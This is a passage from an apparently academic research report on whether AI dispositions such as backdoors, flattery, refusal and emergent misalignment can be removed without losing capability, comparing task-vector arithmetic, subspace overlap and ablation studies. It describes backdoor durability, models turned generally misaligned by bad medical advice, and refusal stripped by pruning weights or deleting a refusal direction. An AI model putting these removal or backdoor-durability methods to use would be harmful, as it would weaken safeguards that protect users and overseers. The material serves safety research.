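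Most task vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. Among the eight image-classification tasks that Ilharco and colleagues studied, the largest cosines were between related tasks, such as two that use satellite photographs. A small cosine between a disposition and a capability is therefore normal. To interpret it, the experimenter needs both a baseline from unrelated capabilities, as with shared features, and the cosine between two runs that teach the same capability with different examples.

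### Adding and subtracting vectors

Subtracting a disposition's vector is a simple form of targeted removal. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, and compared the edited model with several alternatives.

| Change to the original model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 16.4 |
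| Toxicity vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to raise the loss on toxic comments | 0% | Above 10¹⁰ |

(Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

Subtracting the task vector removed most of the toxicity with little damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text, so toxicity and text prediction were barely entangled on this measure. In the largest image model, subtracting task vectors cut average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0% and accuracy on ImageNet, a general photo dataset, from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount, so that loss is not evidence of entanglement.

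Subtracting the vector of a freshly implanted disposition is uninformative, because w₀ + τ_D − τ_D is the clean model. The experimenter needs a model that has learned something useful since the disposition was implanted. For example, one could train a backdoored model on mathematics, subtract the backdoor's vector, and check whether the new mathematical skill survives.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, define the ideal case. Two task vectors have weight disentanglement if each one changes the model's outputs only on its own task's inputs. For a disposition and a capability, their measure of the departure from this ideal is

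ξ(α, β) = E_D[dist(f(x; w₀ + ατ_D), f(x; w₀ + ατ_D + βτ_K))] + E_K[dist(f(x; w₀ + βτ_K), f(x; w₀ + ατ_D + βτ_K))]

f is the model's output, α and β scale the two vectors, and E_D and E_K are averages over disposition prompts and capability prompts. The distance is 1 if two answers differ and 0 if they match. KL divergence would work better for free text, where wording always varies.

Suppose adding a mathematics vector changes 30% of the answers to disposition prompts, while adding the disposition vector changes 5% of the answers to mathematics problems. The error is the sum, 0.35, but the two terms should be reported separately. The first is similar to a measure of how much mathematics training would change the disposition, and the second shows how much the disposition vector affects mathematics. The definition also assumes that the two tasks share no inputs. This assumption fits a backdoor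 with an unusual trigger better than it fits flattery, which can appear in the answer to a mathematics question.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues studied CLIP, a family of models that match images to text. The error was small close to the starting weights and grew once α and β exceeded 1. They also fine-tuned a linearised version of each model, whose outputs change in exact proportion to changes in the weights. Subtracting a task vector from one linearised model reduced average accuracy on the target task to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% for the ordinary version, and the two versions had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. The tasks and starting weights were the same in both cases, so how cleanly a behaviour can be subtracted depends on how the model learned it as well as on the behaviour itself.

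### Angles that ignore sensitivity

The cosine treats every weight as equally important. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, derive what disentanglement requires when a model responds linearly to weight changes. The capability vector leaves the disposition alone if

τ_K′J(x) = 0 for every disposition prompt x

where J(x) is the gradient of the model's output on x. The condition does not mention the angle between τ_K and τ_D. What matters is how τ_K changes the outputs, and some weights affect the outputs far more than others.

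Suppose a model has two weights with F = diag(100, 1), and the task vectors are (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1). Their cosine is (0.01 − 1) / 1.01 = −0.98, so each seems to undo the other. The Fisher-weighted cosine is

cos_F = τ_D′Fτ_K / √(τ_D′Fτ_D × τ_K′Fτ_K)

The numerator is 100 × 0.01 − 1 = 0. Each vector alone changes the outputs by ½ × (1 + 1) = 1. Applying both moves the weights by (0.2, 0), which changes the outputs by ½ × 100 × 0.04 = 2. This is the sum of the separate effects, so neither vector undoes the other.

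The raw cosine can also miss a strong relationship. With the same F, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but their Fisher-weighted cosine is 99/101 = 0.98. They have nearly the same effect because they make the same change to the weight with the larger Fisher value. Most task vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, but this doesn't guarantee that their effects are independent.

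The experimenter can calculate cos_F from sampled gradients, as with capability cost. The numerator is calculated by multiplying each gradient's inner product with one vector by its inner product with the other, then averaging over the gradients. The gradients average to zero over the model's own responses, so cos_F is the correlation between the two vectors' first-order effects on log-probability.

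Even a weighted cosine of zero is not enough to satisfy the condition that Liu and colleagues derive. In the first example, the second vector changes the outputs as much as the first does. The weighted cosine shows whether two effects reinforce or cancel each other. The experimenter must compute the exposure, ½ τ_K′F_Dτ_K, to find out whether τ_K disturbs the disposition at all.

### Subspace overlap

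A single cosine can also miss structure within a weight matrix. Singular value decomposition breaks the change in a matrix into directions, ranked by how much of the change each accounts for. The leading directions span a subspace, and the subspaces of two updates can overlap substantially even if the cosine between the updates is close to zero.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, use a measure called mode subspace overlap:

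MSO = ‖Q_D′Q_K‖² / min(k_D, k_K)

The columns of Q_D and Q_K are the leading k_D and k_K directions of the two updates, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if they coincide. Random subspaces of an n-dimensional space have an average overlap of max(k_D, k_K)/n.

This baseline can be high. Random planes in three-dimensional space have an average overlap of 2/3. Two planes that meet at right angles share one line, so their overlap is 0.5, which is below chance. The measure also ignores sign, so an update and its exact reverse have an overlap of 1, although one strengthens the disposition and the other removes it.

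### Whether safety has directions of its own

Some methods for protecting a model's refusals assume that safety occupies its own subspace, and that a developer can therefore filter harmful changes out of later training. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption in two Llama models and three Qwen2.5 models, with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each model, they subtracted the base version's weights from those of the aligned version, which its developer had trained to be helpful and safe.

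They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along the leading directions of the alignment vector. Both kinds of update kept about the same share of their squared length, and they kept just as much when projected onto random directions. If the leading directions were specific to safety, the harmful updates should have kept a larger share than the mathematics updates.

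The leading directions nevertheless had a larger effect on behaviour. The table compares the leading quarter of the alignment vector's directions with a random quarter.

| Model | Maths, before and after full update | Maths, leading quarter | Maths, random quarter | Harmfulness, before and after full update | Harmfulness, leading quarter | Harmfulness, random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
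| Llama-3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 21% | 16% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20% → 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |

(Maths is accuracy on GSM8K after training on mathematics. Harmfulness is a judge model's average score, from 1 to 5, after training on harmful answers.)

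Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training along these directions has a large effect, whether useful or harmful, and that safety is deeply entangled with general learning. Their results do not rule out directions that matter more to safety. In Llama-2 7B, the leading quarter reproduced 26% more of the full effect on harmfulness than the random quarter did, but only 10% more of the effect on mathematics. The leading quarter's advantage was larger for harmfulness than for mathematics in four of the five models. But the mathematics scores are rounded to whole percentages and sometimes change by only a few points, so this difference may be noise.

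The paper's second test used a model trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. Removing the part of the update along the alignment directions lowered both mathematical accuracy and harmfulness. This hurt mathematics more than removing random directions did, with no clear extra gain in safety. The paper's tables for this experiment appear to show the results of keeping the alignment directions rather than removing them, so these findings rely on its plots.

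The third test compared the subspaces directly. Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, and the harmful update overlapped most with the mathematics update. If safety had its own subspace, the harmful update should have overlapped most with the alignment vector, since the harmful update weakens safety and the alignment vector strengthens it.

The training procedure could explain part of this result. The mathematics and harmful updates started from the same aligned model and used the same settings, while the alignment vector came from the developer's own, much longer training of the base model. Comparing mathematics with another harmless subject, such as programming, would show how much overlap the shared procedure creates.

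Ponkshe and colleagues also made their own safety-tuned versions of the two Llama models by training the base models on safe answers. In these versions, the mathematics update overlapped more with the safety update than the harmful update did. But this safety tuning was weak, so its update is a poor guide to which directions in weight space make a model safe. The tuning lowered harmfulness from 4.27 to 3.54 in Llama-2 7B, whereas the developer's aligned version scored 1.74.

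In two of the Qwen models, MMLU scores and refusals of harmless prompts stayed almost constant however much of the update was kept, so the results do not seem to come from a general loss of ability or from excessive refusals.

### Safety training with LoRA

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, October 2025) reports that safety can be largely separate from a model's other abilities. The team trained three models with 7 to 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests, using 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA training cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 18.3% to 0.45%, while MMLU fell only from 54.5% to 53.5%. Training all the weights on the same data stopped nearly every jailbreak, but MMLU fell to 9.3%. Models trained this way often refused harmless requests, so much of that fall may reflect refusals rather than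 lost knowledge.

To explain why full fine-tuning does more damage than LoRA, Mou and colleagues compared the eight main input directions of each safety update with those of the original weight matrix. The largest cosine between an update direction and an original direction was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. The LoRA updates were longer in most layers, so length alone would have wrongly predicted that LoRA does more damage.

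The two papers are compatible because Mou and colleagues compare safety updates with the original weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues compare them with later updates. Suppose the original weights act mainly along one direction, and safety training and mathematics training both change the weights only along a second, perpendicular direction. The safety update then has no overlap with the original weights and complete overlap with the mathematics update. Ponkshe and colleagues also trained all the weights, and Mou and colleagues found substantial overlap in that case too.

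The low overlap may have more to do with LoRA than with safety. Among 64 cosines between random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest is typically about 0.04, so a value below 0.1 is not far from chance. In the usual form of LoRA, the matrix A starts random and B starts at zero. The correction's input directions come from the rows of A, so they are random at first and may stay largely so. Training seems to have some influence, because LoRA corrections for finance and programming overlapped more with the original weights than the safety correction did. They also damaged general performance more. Measuring A's overlap before training would show how much of the separation was there from the start.

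This geometry might help explain why backdoors implanted with LoRA are less durable than those implanted by full fine-tuning. If a LoRA backdoor lies along directions that the original model barely uses, later training could overwrite it without damaging anything useful. But lying along those directions could also make the backdoor more durable. Training changes a weight matrix along the inputs it receives, so if ordinary prompts produce little activity along the backdoor's directions, ordinary training should hardly affect it.

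The link is therefore only suggestive, especially since Mou and colleagues studied refusals rather than backdoors and used mostly different models. Measuring overlap at higher ranks would help test it. LoRA backdoors became more durable as their rank rose towards 2,048, so if overlap with the original weights makes a backdoor durable, overlap should increase with rank too. Mou and colleagues measured it only for ranks from 4 to 20.

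### General and narrow misalignment

Two different task vectors can fit the same training data. A model trained on bad medical advice often becomes generally misaligned and gives sexist or violent answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can learn to misbehave only on the training topic, but that general misalignment is more stable and efficient.

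In the team's early experiments, training a 48-layer model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice led it to give bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not confine the bad behavior to medicine. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. When there were enough good examples to eliminate general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

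The team therefore penalised the KL divergence between the trained model and the original on non-medical examples. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The team trained general and narrow versions in three forms: a rank-1 LoRA correction, a rank-32 LoRA correction, and a single vector added to the model's activations.

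To measure efficiency, the researchers rescaled each trained correction to a range of lengths and recorded the loss on the medical training data. The general version reached a lower loss than the narrow one, usually at a shorter length. One of them suggested that a narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not, and that its loss rises sharply whenever it misclassifies a medical question.

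To measure stability, they mixed each correction x with random noise y at right angles to it:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

If y has the same length as x, the result has that length too. With ε = 0.6, for example, the result is 0.8x + 0.6y. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow version than for the general one.

When the team dropped the KL penalty and continued training on the medical data, the narrow models became generally misaligned. Training a generally misaligned model with the penalty eventually made it narrow. With a weaker penalty, some models looked narrow at first but became generally misaligned when the team scaled up their task vectors. The penalty had suppressed the general behaviour without eliminating it, so scaling up a task vector can reveal a disposition that ordinary testing misses.

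Soligo and colleagues also found that, for a given length, the general correction changed the model's predictions on pre-training text more than the narrow one did. Of their measures, this is the closest to entanglement with general capabilities. For small changes, a larger effect on predictions corresponds to a larger τ′Fτ on ordinary text.

### Random noise and further training

Robustness to random noise is different from robustness to training. Noise spreads over every direction, most of which may have little effect on the disposition, while training can concentrate on the directions that change it. Near a minimum of a loss with curvature H over n weights, a random change of length s raises the loss by an average of

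s² tr(H) / (2n)

A change of length s along the most sensitive direction raises the loss by s²h/2, where h is the largest curvature. If one of 1,000 weights has a curvature of 1,000 and the rest have none, a random change of length 1 raises the loss by 0.5 on average, while a change of the same length to the sensitive weight alone raises it by 500.

The same difference appeared in GPT-2, where subtracting the toxicity vector reduced toxicity but adding a random vector of the same size did not. Ponkshe and colleagues cite similar results for safety training, in which random changes within a region around the aligned weights left safety intact, but fine-tuning moved the weights out of that region.

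The model returned to general misalignment while training on more of the same bad medical advice. This shows which version of the behaviour training on this data favours, but leaves open which version would better survive training on good answers. The general version might be easier to remove, because a generally misaligned model misbehaves on many kinds of question, so good answers on almost any subject can correct it directly. A narrow model misbehaves only on medical questions, and an ordinary dataset may contain few of those.

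Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated their measures as predictors. To test whether stability predicts durability, an experimenter could train both versions on good answers, in separate runs with and without medical questions, and compare how much bad medical advice remains after each run.

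## Capability loss under targeted ablation

Ablation is the most direct of the five measures. The experimenter deletes the parts of a model that a disposition depends on and checks which abilities disappear with it. The method measures this loss as a change in test scores, so it does not assume that weight changes are small.

### Taking the measurement

The procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the model's components by their effect on the behaviour, using one set of disposition prompts.
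2. Ablate components from the top of the ranking until the behaviour rate on a second set of prompts has fallen by a fixed share, such as half.
3. Test the ablated model on the near and distant capability sets.
4. Repeat the test with control ablations.

The second set of prompts is needed because some components rank highly by chance on the original prompts. Measuring the fall in flattery on those same prompts would exaggerate it, and the experimenter would stop ablating too soon. Reading some of the outputs also helps, because flattery also falls if the ablated model writes gibberish.

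Ablating almost any part of a network does some damage, so a capability loss means little without a control. The simplest control ablates the same number of randomly chosen components of the same type in the same layers. But components that drive any given behaviour tend to be more active than average, so a targeted ablation will often reduce capability more than a random one of equal size, even if the disposition has no special link to the capability.

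A second control matches the effect on outputs instead. The experimenter ablates random components until the model's answers to the disposition prompts have changed as much, measured by KL divergence, as they did under the targeted ablation. Matching on capability prompts would make the capability losses similar by construction, so comparing them would be uninformative.

A normalised score is then

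score = (capability lost to targeted ablation − capability lost to control) / share of behaviour removed

where each capability loss is a share of the original score above chance. Suppose the ablation cuts a model's flattery rate from 80% to 40%, which removes half the behaviour. On a test with four options per question, accuracy falls from 75% to 65%, a loss of 10/50 = 0.2. A random ablation of equal size lowers accuracy to 72.5%, a loss of 0.05, so the score is (0.2 − 0.05)/0.5 = 0.3. A random ablation of equal effect lowers accuracy to 60%, a loss of 0.3, and the score against that control is −0.2.

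Deleting the components behind flattery lowers the test score more than deleting average components does, but less than an equally disruptive random ablation. Each control needs several random sets, because a single set may happen to include a vital component.

### Four kinds of ablation

- Zeroing sets a component's activation to 0. If a neuron normally varies between 4 and 6, later layers have adapted to a value of about 5, and a sudden 0 can disrupt them even if the neuron carries no useful information.
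- Mean replacement sets the activation to its average over some reference prompts, which removes the information but keeps the usual level. The reference prompts must not bring out the disposition. If a neuron is at 5 when a backdoor's trigger is present and at 0 otherwise, averaging over triggered prompts gives 5 and leaves the backdoor running.
- Projection removes one direction r, of length 1, from an activation vector x, leaving x − (r′x)r. With x = (5, 0) and r = (0.6, 0.8), the result is (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along r. This suits a disposition that shares neurons with a capability but has a direction of its own.
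- Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero. It can cut one of a neuron's connections and leave the others, so it can separate two behaviours that use the same neuron in different ways.

Projection has the same fault as zeroing when activations usually have a large component along r. Replacing that component with its average fixes the problem. The four methods do different amounts of incidental damage, so scores for two dispositions are comparable only if they come from the same method.

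None of these methods searches for the least damaging weight change, so an ablation can do more damage than removing the disposition requires. In the earlier two-weight example, the straight route did 3.38 units of damage, while the least damaging route did 1.18.

### Pruning the weights behind refusal

The two best-known ablation studies of a disposition, both from 2024, examine refusal in chat models that developers have since replaced. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) pruned weights in two Llama-2 chat models. For each weight, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the loss on refusals of harmful requests and, separately, on ordinary instructions.

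Pruning the weights that mattered most to refusal made the 7-billion-parameter model stop refusing, but its average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 58% to about 35%. Guessing would score roughly 37%, so the model had lost nearly all the ability those benchmarks measure. The study also counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, so nonsense from a broken model would count as a success.

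But when the team spared the weights that also mattered for following ordinary instructions, pruning less than 3% of the weights stopped nearly all refusals while accuracy stayed above 50%. This could still be a substantial loss, since a fall from 58% to 50% would remove about two-fifths of the model's above-chance performance. A variant that deleted directions from the weight matrices did better, in one case keeping accuracy at 58% while 71% to 97% of harmful requests succeeded, depending on the test.

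Refusal therefore looks deeply entangled with general ability if the experimenter deletes the weights most important to refusal, but barely entangled if the experimenter first excludes those that general ability also relies on. The second result is closer to the capability loss that removal would cause, because a developer would also try to spare the shared weights. But Wei and colleagues searched over many settings and reported the best trade-offs, so those figures may be somewhat optimistic.

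### Deleting a single direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found in each a direction in activation space whose removal greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests. The table gives capability scores before and after removal for the largest model in each family.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
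|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

(ARC is a set of school science questions. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.)

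Arditi and colleagues found that deleting the refusal direction hardly changed scores for knowledge, science and mathematics. By contrast, amplifying a refusal feature cut Phi-3 Mini's GSM8K score by at least 12 points. The models differ, but the comparison supports the suspicion that much of the damage from steering comes from the intervention itself. Arditi and colleagues also found that deleting the direction disturbed the models' text predictions less than adding a direction did.

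TruthfulQA scores fell in all five models. The test's questions cover stereotypes, conspiracies and misinformation, which the researchers note are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. TruthfulQA therefore measures a capability close to refusal, while the other three tests measure more distant ones. Averaging all four scores would have hidden this drop, the only one that was consistent across models.

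The losses are small partly because the team chose each direction from many candidates, preferring those that left other behaviour unchanged. That is a reasonable way to look for a method of removing a disposition with little capability loss. A fair control would apply the same selection to its random directions.

Later work has revised the claim that refusal has one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* derived separate directions from 11 sets of prompts, including harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond a model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Deleting the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities.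 Deleting a direction derived from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusal more broadly.

*Minionese* (2026) summarises two other revisions. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated the direction for refusing from the direction for recognising that a request is harmful. The capability scores in the table therefore apply to one component of refusal on one kind of prompt. To score refusal in general, an experimenter has to include the other kinds of prompt when locating it and when measuring how much it falls.

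For emergent misalignment, the closest result comes from steering rather than ablation. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that steering activations away from a "misaligned persona" direction almost completely suppressed misbehaviour in a model trained on insecure code, but worked less well in one trained on bad legal advice. The post gives no capability scores, so the result shows how much the direction controls the behaviour but not what else depends on it. Further training on 120 examples of secure code also reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment to 0%. It would be useful to know whether the legal-advice model, where steering worked less well, also needed more examples.

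The Llama backdoors would suit a full ablation study because researchers already know the triggers and have measured how long the backdoors last.

### Why ablation can overstate resistance

Ablation removes a component from every computation that uses it, so it can reduce capabilities much more than training against the same disposition does. For example, if flattery and clear explanations use the same feature, ablating the feature damages both, while training can weaken only the feature's connection to flattery or override flattery later in the network.

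An experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning can weaken refusal without changing the weights most important to it. They froze those weights in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and fine-tuned the rest on harmless Alpaca examples. With 50 examples, harmful requests succeeded 91% of the time whether the team froze none of the model's weights or almost half of them. Freezing two-thirds lowered the rate only to 85%. With 10 examples, freezing two-thirds helped more, cutting the rate from 53% to 23%.

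Fine-tuning weakened refusal without changing the weights that ablation had identified as critical, so the capability loss from deleting those weights is a poor predictor of the capability loss from this fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism.

### Why ablation can understate resistance

A network may have backup components that do little while the main ones work but produce the same behaviour when those fail. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. It can happen without further training because later layers respond to what earlier layers output.

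Backup mechanisms make a disposition look removable with little capability loss if the experimenter stops ablating too soon. For example, a model might flatter using a few dedicated neurons on some prompts, and on others using components it also uses for conversation. Ablating the dedicated neurons would halve the rate of flattery without damaging any capability, so the measured entanglement would be zero. Removing the remaining half would badly damage conversation. Measuring capability loss after removing 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% of the behaviour would reveal the sudden increase in damage.

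Self-repair can also cause the opposite error, an overestimate of entanglement. If a backup hides the importance of a main component during the ranking step, the experimenter may delete many irrelevant components before the behaviour falls, and wrongly attribute the resulting capability loss to removing the disposition. Ablating components in groups helps. So does learning a mask for all of them together, which Elhelo and colleagues did for facts.

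Some of the 2024 refusal results fit the idea of a second route. After Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-2 70B, harmful requests succeeded 63% of the time without the developer's standard safety instructions and 4% of the time with them. The Qwen models showed no such difference. Something in the edited Llama model could evidently still produce refusals, although the experiment does not identify it.

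Ablation also understates resistance when it removes only the visible expression of a disposition. If recognising harm and refusing to help use separate directions, deleting the refusal direction can stop the refusals but leave the recognition intact. The ablation has then removed only the part that can be deleted with little capability loss. The part that remains may be more widely shared with other capabilities, or may let the refusals return after a few examples.

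Research on knowledge offers a parallel. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) located weight vectors that encode particular concepts and found that existing unlearning methods barely changed them. The methods mostly suppressed the knowledge while the model was running. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts. A low behaviour rate after ablation may therefore reflect suppression or erasure, depending on where the experimenter ablates. The relearning comparison with a clean model can help distinguish the two here too.

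### Whether finding a behaviour says where to train

The components that an ablation identifies seem like the natural ones to train. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested a similar assumption on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They located each fact by causal tracing, which corrupts the subject's name in the prompt, restores the original activations around one layer, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. They then edited the weights at various layers to replace each fact with a false one.

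Tracing a fact's location barely predicted where an edit would work. At the layer the editing method normally uses, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages partly reflect a ceiling effect, because edits achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement on average at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues report that the conclusion held for other editing methods, models and datasets. Even in a variant of the task that closely matched causal tracing, where tracing results were related to edit success, the choice of layer predicted success much better.

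*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) reports much the same result for a disposition, truthfulness, in the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca. Wang and Veitch used classifiers trained on activations to pick the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, that best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple edit to those heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like strong evidence that truthfulness depends on the chosen heads.

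When the researchers trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads were often as effective as the chosen ones, and both came close to matching fine-tuning across all the heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five each came that close alone, and none of the five had distinguished true answers from false ones especially well. An edit can make a model truthful by adding a new influence on its answers, even if the edited head had nothing to do with truthfulness before.

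Both studies depend on methods for finding a behaviour, and those methods might simply have looked in the wrong place. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, removed that uncertainty by deciding in advance where a model would store its knowledge. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo2-7B and a set of questions about invented authors:

1. They trained each model on 90% of the questions, using all its weights.
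2. They taught it the other 10% by changing only the outgoing weights of a randomly chosen tenth of its neurons.
3. They tried to unlearn that 10% by training either the same weights or those of a different random tenth.

Training the correct weights gave no reliable advantage. With one unlearning method on Llama, the area under the curve of forgetting against retention was 0.619 for the correct weights and 0.625 for the wrong ones. The differences were similarly small for four methods on two models, with every p-value above 0.3. Training the wrong weights could also reproduce, about as closely as training the correct ones, the internal outputs of a model that had never seen the forgotten questions.

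In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also fixed the location in advance, but found that location mattered. They trained personal details of invented people into chosen weights of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights. Each of six groups of people was assigned its own 5% of the eligible weights, while ordinary text updated the whole network. They then compared three existing unlearning methods with a simple one that could change only the weights holding the details to be forgotten.

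The existing methods mostly missed those weights. On a scale where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect, the most precise of them scored 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model, compared with 0.915 for the restricted method. The researchers then retrained the models to answer questions about other people and checked whether the forgotten details came back. The restricted method leaked the least for email addresses, and the best existing method matched it for numerical details.

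Lee and colleagues compared forgetting with retention during unlearning, while the clearest benefit in Boglioni and colleagues' LACUNA study appeared after further training. A developer may be able to suppress a piece of knowledge by changing any of many sets of weights, but erase it only by changing the ones that originally stored it. But LACUNA's restricted method also used a different training objective from the methods it was compared with, and the study did not test that objective on an equally large set of wrong weights. Running LACUNA's retraining test on Lee and colleagues' two sets of models would show whether location alone makes forgetting last.

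How researchers locate knowledge may also matter. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that trace the parts of a network with the greatest effect on its output against a method that finds where the network looks up a fact. It proposes that the lookup stage is the better place to edit, since knowledge left in the activations might reach the output by another path. A disposition could have the same structure, with early layers detecting an occasion to misbehave and later layers producing the misbehaviour.

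These results limit how well an ablation score for entanglement can predict resistance to removal. The score describes how the model works now, but how hard the disposition is to remove depends on every weight that training could change. Training the whole network may avoid the shared components entirely, so training only the components that ablation identified may make removal harder than necessary.

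### Retraining with the ablation held in place

A stronger version of the measure lets the model adapt before the final capability test:

1. Ablate the located components until the behaviour rate falls by the chosen amount.
2. Train the rest of the model briefly on capability examples, with the ablation still in force.
3. Give the original model the same training, as a baseline.
4. Measure the difference in capability that remains between the two, and test the behaviour again.

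Without the restriction in step 2, training could rebuild the deleted components. The experimenter keeps pruned weights at zero after every update. For a deleted direction, the projection has to stay active throughout training, because the updated weights could otherwise start writing along that direction again. The training answers should come from the original model, so that any recovery does not reflect a new style or new knowledge.

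On a test with 25% chance accuracy, the original model might score 75% and the ablated model 55%. The ablated model has immediately lost 20 of the original's 50 points above chance, a loss of 20/50 = 0.4. After the same short training, the original scores 76% and the ablated model 70%, so the remaining loss is 6/50 = 0.12. Most of the immediate loss came from a dependence that the model could quickly replace. If a random ablation of equal size leaves a loss of 0.04 after the same training, the excess loss from the targeted ablation is 0.08.

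In the small-step approximation, this procedure is closely related to Optimal Brain Surgeon. Retraining makes the same kind of compensating adjustment across the whole network, without needing an inverse Fisher matrix. If the behaviour stays low, the capability loss that remains after retraining is an upper bound on the minimum loss needed to remove the behaviour, since another method might remove it with less.

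The closest precedent is the pre-training in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, where the models' biology weights were disabled on some of the non-biology articles. The measure proposed here instead disables weights in a finished model and records how much capability the model loses.

Retraining has to be limited, because with enough data a network could relearn almost any skill and every disposition would look unentangled. One sensible limit is the amount of training a developer would use to remove the disposition. Measuring after 50, 200 and 800 steps would also show whether the capability loss has levelled off or is still shrinking.

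Retraining may restore the behaviour through components that the ablation missed. The experimenter then has to find and ablate those too, and retrain again, until the behaviour no longer returns. The final capability loss will include the effect of ablating these backup components, which a single ablation would have left out. If the behaviour keeps returning until the capability is ruined, the two depend on each other in a way that this kind of retraining cannot undo.

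## Testing which measure predicts resistance

No published study appears to have computed several of these measures on the same set of models and checked which best predicts how long a disposition lasts. Researchers have made similar comparisons for related questions, such as how much a model forgets when it learns something new. Their results suggest which measures are most promising, but none of these comparisons involved removing a disposition.

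### Comparisons on related questions

The largest comparison is about merging, which combines the weights of separately fine-tuned models into one. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, fine-tuned two versions of an image model on 20 classification tasks and merged the models for every pair of tasks by five methods. Before merging, they computed 28 measures for each of the 190 pairs. They fitted a weighted sum of these measures to predict how much accuracy the merged model would keep, and tested it on pairs that included a task left out of the fitting. The average correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.54 for one version and 0.65 for the other. They then repeated the analysis, leaving out one group of measures at a time.

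| Measures left out | Change in correlation, ViT-B/16 | Change in correlation, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | −0.149 | −0.131 |
| Overlap between leading directions of the weight changes | −0.045 | −0.014 |
| Activations | +0.002 | −0.059 |
| Task-vector angles and lengths | −0.008 | −0.013 |
| Effective rank (how many directions the two task vectors fill) | +0.020 | +0.012 |

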